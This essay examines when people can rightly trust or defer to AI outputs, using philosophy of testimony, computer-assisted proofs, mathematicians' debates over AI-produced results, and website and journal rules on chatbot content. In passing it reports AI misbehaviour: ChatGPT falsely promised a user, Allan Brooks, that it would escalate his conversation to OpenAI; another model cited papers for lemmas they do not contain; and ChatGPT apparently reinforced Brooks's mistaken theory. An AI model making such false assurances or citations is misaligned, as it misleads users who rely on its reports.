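Goldman's novice listens to people who believe what they say and mean to inform others. Some philosophers argue that a language model does neither, so its output isn't testimony. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) reply in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, provided it tracks the truth reliably. People are right to rely on a thermometer, for example, even though it has no beliefs about the temperature.

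It is better to treat a chatbot as an instrument than to treat its assurances as a person's word. A person who tells you something also vouches for it, and you can blame them if they were careless. Nobody vouched for ChatGPT's promise to Allan Brooks that it would escalate his conversation to OpenAI. You trust an instrument because someone has tested it against known values, and only over the range they tested, so a user should ask for evidence of such tests.

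Still, a thermometer measures one quantity, and its reading doesn't depend on what the user hopes to see. It also gives no reasons, whereas a chatbot can produce a derivation that a reader can examine line by line. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) instead applies the standards for trustworthy testimony to AI systems, without assuming that the systems believe anything.

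Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't enough to justify relying on an answer. The system must also make its limits clear, and keep doing so when the user presses it. It must let the user see the evidence for a claim and contest it. It must treat users, and other people its answers affect, as people with knowledge of their own. In First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed the evidence requirement when it cited published papers for lemmas that weren't in them.

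A source doesn't always have to show its working or indicate uncertainty before people can trust it. People reasonably rely on pocket calculators, which do neither, because calculators do a few well-tested things. These requirements matter most when the user doesn't know how accurate the system is on the question at hand, as is usually the case with a chatbot.

### Whether a better judge should replace your own reasons

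Suppose that a system really is more reliable than the person using it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange asks whether that person should adopt its answer outright or weigh it against their own reasons. He calls outright adoption "AI preemptionism". On this view, the system's output replaces the user's reasons for or against a claim. Linda Zagzebski had defended the same attitude towards human authorities. The main argument for it has four premises:

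1. In some domain, the system is right more often than the user.
2. The user wants true beliefs and wants to avoid false ones.
3. A user who weighs the system's answer against their own reasons will sometimes overrule it.
4. When that happens the user will usually be wrong, because the system is more reliable.

Users should therefore set their own reasons aside. For example, suppose a system gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right, a user gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, with the system right on 28.5% and the user right on 3.5%. If the user always accepts the system's answer, their accuracy will be 95%. If they keep their own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, it will fall to about 89%.

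But users don't have to choose at random which answers to overrule, so premise 4 can fail. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the system improves accuracy if it is wrong in more than half of the cases they pick, however good its overall record is. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment couldn't pick such cases, but Karagila could, because he knew what was in his own proof.

Lange raises three objections to preemptionism and thinks AI makes each one stronger. The first is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. People may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account, and so never mention them. This is a danger in technical questions, where someone who asks about a superconductor without saying that its atoms are isolated may get a correct answer about a different material.

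Another objection is that people can become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authority. Lange says AI systems' mistakes are harder to detect than human experts' because the systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. That is less true of chatbots than of the medical systems he mostly has in mind, since some models now decline many questions. But Brooks's experience fits the worry, because he built up a body of beliefs with ChatGPT and used ChatGPT to check them.

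Lange's third objection is that replacing your reasons with a bare verdict leaves you with no reasons of your own. He gives the example of a doctor who adopts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan led to it. If the diagnosis later turns out to be doubtful, the doctor has no other reasons to support it. A proof avoids this problem if the user reads it, because it supplies reasons along with the conclusion.

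Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, which treats the output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In practice, he says, users should defer to a system that has proven reliable unless one of four conditions holds. In the examples below, people had grounds not to defer.

| Reason not to defer | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The claim is outside the area where the system has proved reliable | ChatGPT's verdict on Brooks's new mathematics |
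| Undermined reliability | There are signs of bias or repeated errors | Gemini's objection to a lemma that Karagila's paper doesn't contain |
| Conflicting authority | A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | The journal that had accepted the proof ChatGPT rejected |
| New evidence | The user has a reason the system probably didn't consider | Oppenheim's discovery that harmless linear theories fail Hsu's test |

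This rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the user believes the system's answer, as a preemptionist would. The practical difference is in the last condition, where the user has an independent reason against the answer. A preemptionist would ignore that reason, while Lange would have the user raise it with the system or weigh it against the output.

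In principle, weighing all the evidence can't be worse than replacing your own judgment with the system's, because a perfect weighing would include the fact that the system is usually right. The case for replacement is that people weigh evidence badly. They may give too much weight to an argument because it is their own, or treat any disagreement as a sign that the system has missed something. Someone attached to a theory like Brooks's could find "new evidence" against every criticism, so an exception for new evidence needs a reason that someone else could check.

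### When the model is better than its checker

The best case for replacing a specialist with a model comes from TheoPhysEval, where GPT-6 Astra with web search was right every time it disagreed with a specialist over a number, so overruling it would have introduced errors.

Even a competent checker can make a model's results worse. Suppose that a model gets 980 of 1,000 calculations right. An expert checks them all and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also rejects 49 (5%) of the right ones. If the expert's own answers replace the rejected ones, the number of right answers falls from 980 to at most 941.

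The damage comes from treating the expert's verdict as final. If the expert instead treats a disagreement as a reason to recheck, only 59 calculations need redoing, and ten of them contain real errors. The physicists in TheoPhysEval did something similar, so they ended up agreeing with Astra for reasons they understood.

When there is no time for a second look, it is reasonable to adopt the model's answer if the model has a better record than the expert on the same kind of question and the expert has no specific objection. Few systems met Lange's standard when he wrote, but he mentions clinically validated medical imaging tools as coming close. Astra now has the sort of record he asks for on well-posed physics calculations, though 50 problems is a small sample.

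But somebody has to produce that record. Chandra and colleagues could measure Astra's accuracy only because physicists had worked out the answers separately. Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill to notice when a system goes wrong. They would also lose the skill to test its successor. A profession therefore has good reason to keep some people doing the work themselves, even if this gives one person little reason to distrust one answer today.

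### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians traditionally want more than a high chance of being right. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 in which a computer checked a long list of cases. Two years later Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the theorem.

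Tymoczko thought the computer run filled a gap in the argument, as an experiment would. Mathematical knowledge is supposed to be *a priori*, meaning it rests on reasoning rather than observation, but people believed this theorem partly because of what a machine had done. He held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning one person can grasp and verify all of it.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs also rely on observing that people have done the calculations correctly. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also rule out some human work, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. The mathematicians involved expect it to contain errors but believe specialists could easily fix them. Tanswell and Berg also doubt that the four-colour cases are beyond human patience. There are 1,482 configurations to check,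 far fewer than the 17,495 levels in the phone game Candy Crush Saga.

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Tyler Burge argued that a person can learn a theorem from a computer and still know it a priori. Reading a printout takes eyesight, but so does reading any written proof, and nobody counts eyesight as part of a theorem's justification. According to Burge, people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented to them as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and this can apply to statements from a computer as well as from a person.

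Even if Burge is right about computers in general, the exception for doubt matters a lot with chatbots. A person who knows that models write convincing proofs of false theorems has a reason to doubt the next proof, at least until they learn how often that particular model writes such proofs. Burge's argument works better for a program that checks cases by fixed rules.

Kenny Easwaran suggested in 2009 that the property that matters in a proof is transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced just by considering each of its steps, without having to trust the author. He was trying to explain why mathematicians don't accept certain probabilistic arguments as proofs, even when the chance of error is tiny.

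One example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. The user picks a smaller number at random and does a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. That is probably safer than a long proof by a careful mathematician. But a reader who sees the 20 choices can't tell whether the author picked them at random or tried thousands and kept 20 that passed. The argument isn't transferable because the reader has to trust the author about that, as they would with a screenshot of a chatbot's verdict.

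### Tanswell and Berg on language models

Tanswell and Berg argue that relying on models can't give proper mathematical justification, however accurate the models become, even though a chatbot's written proof looks transferable because an expert can read every step. They accept that relying on a model may give very good reasons of another kind to believe a result, as a leading mathematician's word does.

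Tanswell and Berg's main argument adapts a puzzle about rules from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Someone who has seen only small sums can't tell addition from "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition up to some enormous number and different results after that. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it might have picked up a concept that matches ours in every case so far and differs in the next. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5.

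One objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way and soon correct it when they do. Models are more like an alien intelligence, and they already fail in odd places. This is a fair reason for caution with a new model. But it depends on experience, so it should weaken as experience with models grows, and it doesn't show that no amount of reliability could be enough.

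Having a person check the proof doesn't fully solve the problem either, according to Tanswell and Berg. They call this arrangement a "reverse centaur", a term from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a chess player who trains with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine does the creative work and the person watches for mistakes, like the driver of a car on autopilot. People are bad at this kind of watching and get worse as mistakes become rarer.

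Mathematicians also read one another's proofs selectively, looking hardest at the places where people usually go wrong and assuming that a competent author got the routine parts right. But a model's mistake could be anywhere. The referees in First Proof had this difficulty, so Tanswell and Berg are right that checking is harder than it sounds. The referees still found the gaps in many wrong proofs.

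Tanswell and Berg extend both arguments to proofs that a model translates into a formal language for a computer to check, since the model may mistranslate the theorem. This worry mostly disappears when people have written the formal statement in advance, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis. If the model had used a strange version of addition somewhere in the 17 million lines, Lean would have rejected the step.

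The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a borderline case for Easwaran's test, because an expert could consider any of its steps but not all of them in a lifetime. Tanswell and Berg point out the same ambiguity in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians have largely accepted anyway.

### Accepting a result without understanding it

A person can be right to believe a theorem and still lack most of what mathematicians want from it. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it is only a means to understanding. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could make it harder for new ideas to develop.

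*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example of what a bare answer leaves out. Tim Gowers recalls that at about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have differences 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that taking differences of *n*th powers repeatedly always leads to a constant, *n*! (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes). He didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood this part of algebra much better than he would have otherwise. If a chatbot had simply told him the theorem was true, it would have been right, but he would have learned none of this.

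Gowers declined to sign partly because he doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's main aim. Some mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a way to do it. He counts himself among them, and the letter seems to call their temperament wrong.

Terence Tao, one of the 25, had set out a longer argument in August in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He observes that mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, building theories and training students. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so a solved problem was a good sign that people had learned something. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An AI company can aim directly at solving problems without advancing the other goals.

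Tao follows a single problem to show how much work comes after the solution. Someone has to verify the proof and write it up clearly, and other mathematicians have to absorb and use it. Eventually somebody finds the right general form of the result, often with a better proof, and puts it in a textbook. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can do any of this work.

Human authors tend to slow down or apologise where a proof was hard to find. These signs help the reader, and Tao thinks a polished AI text may remove them. He reproduces a page by the mathematician Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

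Tao concludes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, so building on verified machine proofs adds to their tools. In the same post, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters, but finds it odd for a profession that rewards people by the number of papers they publish to blame machines for producing results.

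Nguyen and Tao are mostly answering different questions. A number theorist who needs the Riemann hypothesis for another proof can now use it with great confidence, as Nguyen says. But no one learns from deference why the hypothesis is true or whether the same method would work elsewhere, which is what Tao means by "incomplete".

### Rules for posting and publishing

Websites had to decide what to do about chatbot answers long before professional mathematicians did. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a programming site in the same network as MathOverflow, banned answers written by ChatGPT. The moderators explained that the answers were often wrong, usually looked good and took almost no effort to produce. Volunteers couldn't check them as fast as people could post them.

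Physics Forums, where PeterDonis published the 2023 article on ChatGPT, requires discussions to be traceable to textbooks or peer-reviewed research. The rule is older than chatbots and saves volunteers from refereeing personal theories. A chatbot's answer is neither a textbook nor a paper, so it doesn't count as a source by itself.

LessWrong's moderators set out a policy on writing with language models in March 2025, when the site was receiving more and more posts that seemed to come from them. Authors could use a model's help but had to verify and understand everything they included. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words.

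The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks something similar of researchers. It came out in June, after a conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Its main recommendations for authors are these:

- **Disclose the tools.** Authors should say which automated tools they used, so that reviewers know what kinds of error to look for.
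- **Take responsibility.** The human authors alone answer for the correctness of the arguments and the references, because readers need someone to hold to account.
- **Credit people.** Authors should make an effort to find the earlier work behind a result, since models often reproduce ideas without citing them. If they can't trace the source, they should say so.
- **Help the reviewers.** Authors should give complete references, and a formal proof where that is feasible, because AI can make a paper harder to check.

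The table tests each of these rules on two claims that came from models. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was right, and GPT-5's criterion in Hsu's paper was wrong.

| Rule | Jacobian counterexample (right) | GPT-5's criterion (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow: no answers written by ChatGPT | Excluded, if the ban covers all models | Excluded, if the poster admits its origin |
| Physics Forums: textbooks or peer-reviewed research | Excluded at first, since it appeared on social media | Allowed, since a journal published it |
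| LessWrong: only what the author has verified and understands | Allowed | Allowed, since Hsu believed he had checked it |
| Leiden Declaration: disclosure and responsibility | Allowed | Allowed, but readers learn where the idea came from |

None of the rules separates the right claim from the wrong one. The Physics Forums rule even gets both wrong, although it would have kept out Brooks's theory and probably keeps out hundreds like it. Such rules are better for protecting volunteers' time than for identifying true claims. A ban makes sense for a site with thousands of anonymous answers and few people to check them, but less sense when one person posts a formula that anyone can test in five minutes.

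The LessWrong rule works against carelessness but not an honest mistake like Hsu's. Tao's test of whether the author could give an expert talk has the same limit, since Hsu has given talks about the paper.

Under the Leiden rule on disclosure, readers of the physics journal would have known that GPT-5 suggested the central equation in Hsu's paper. If the acknowledgements had said so, a referee might have asked whether the equation tested for the right thing, and not only whether the algebra was correct. The rule on responsibility would not have prevented the error, but it makes clear that Hsu, not GPT-5, is responsible for correcting the paper.
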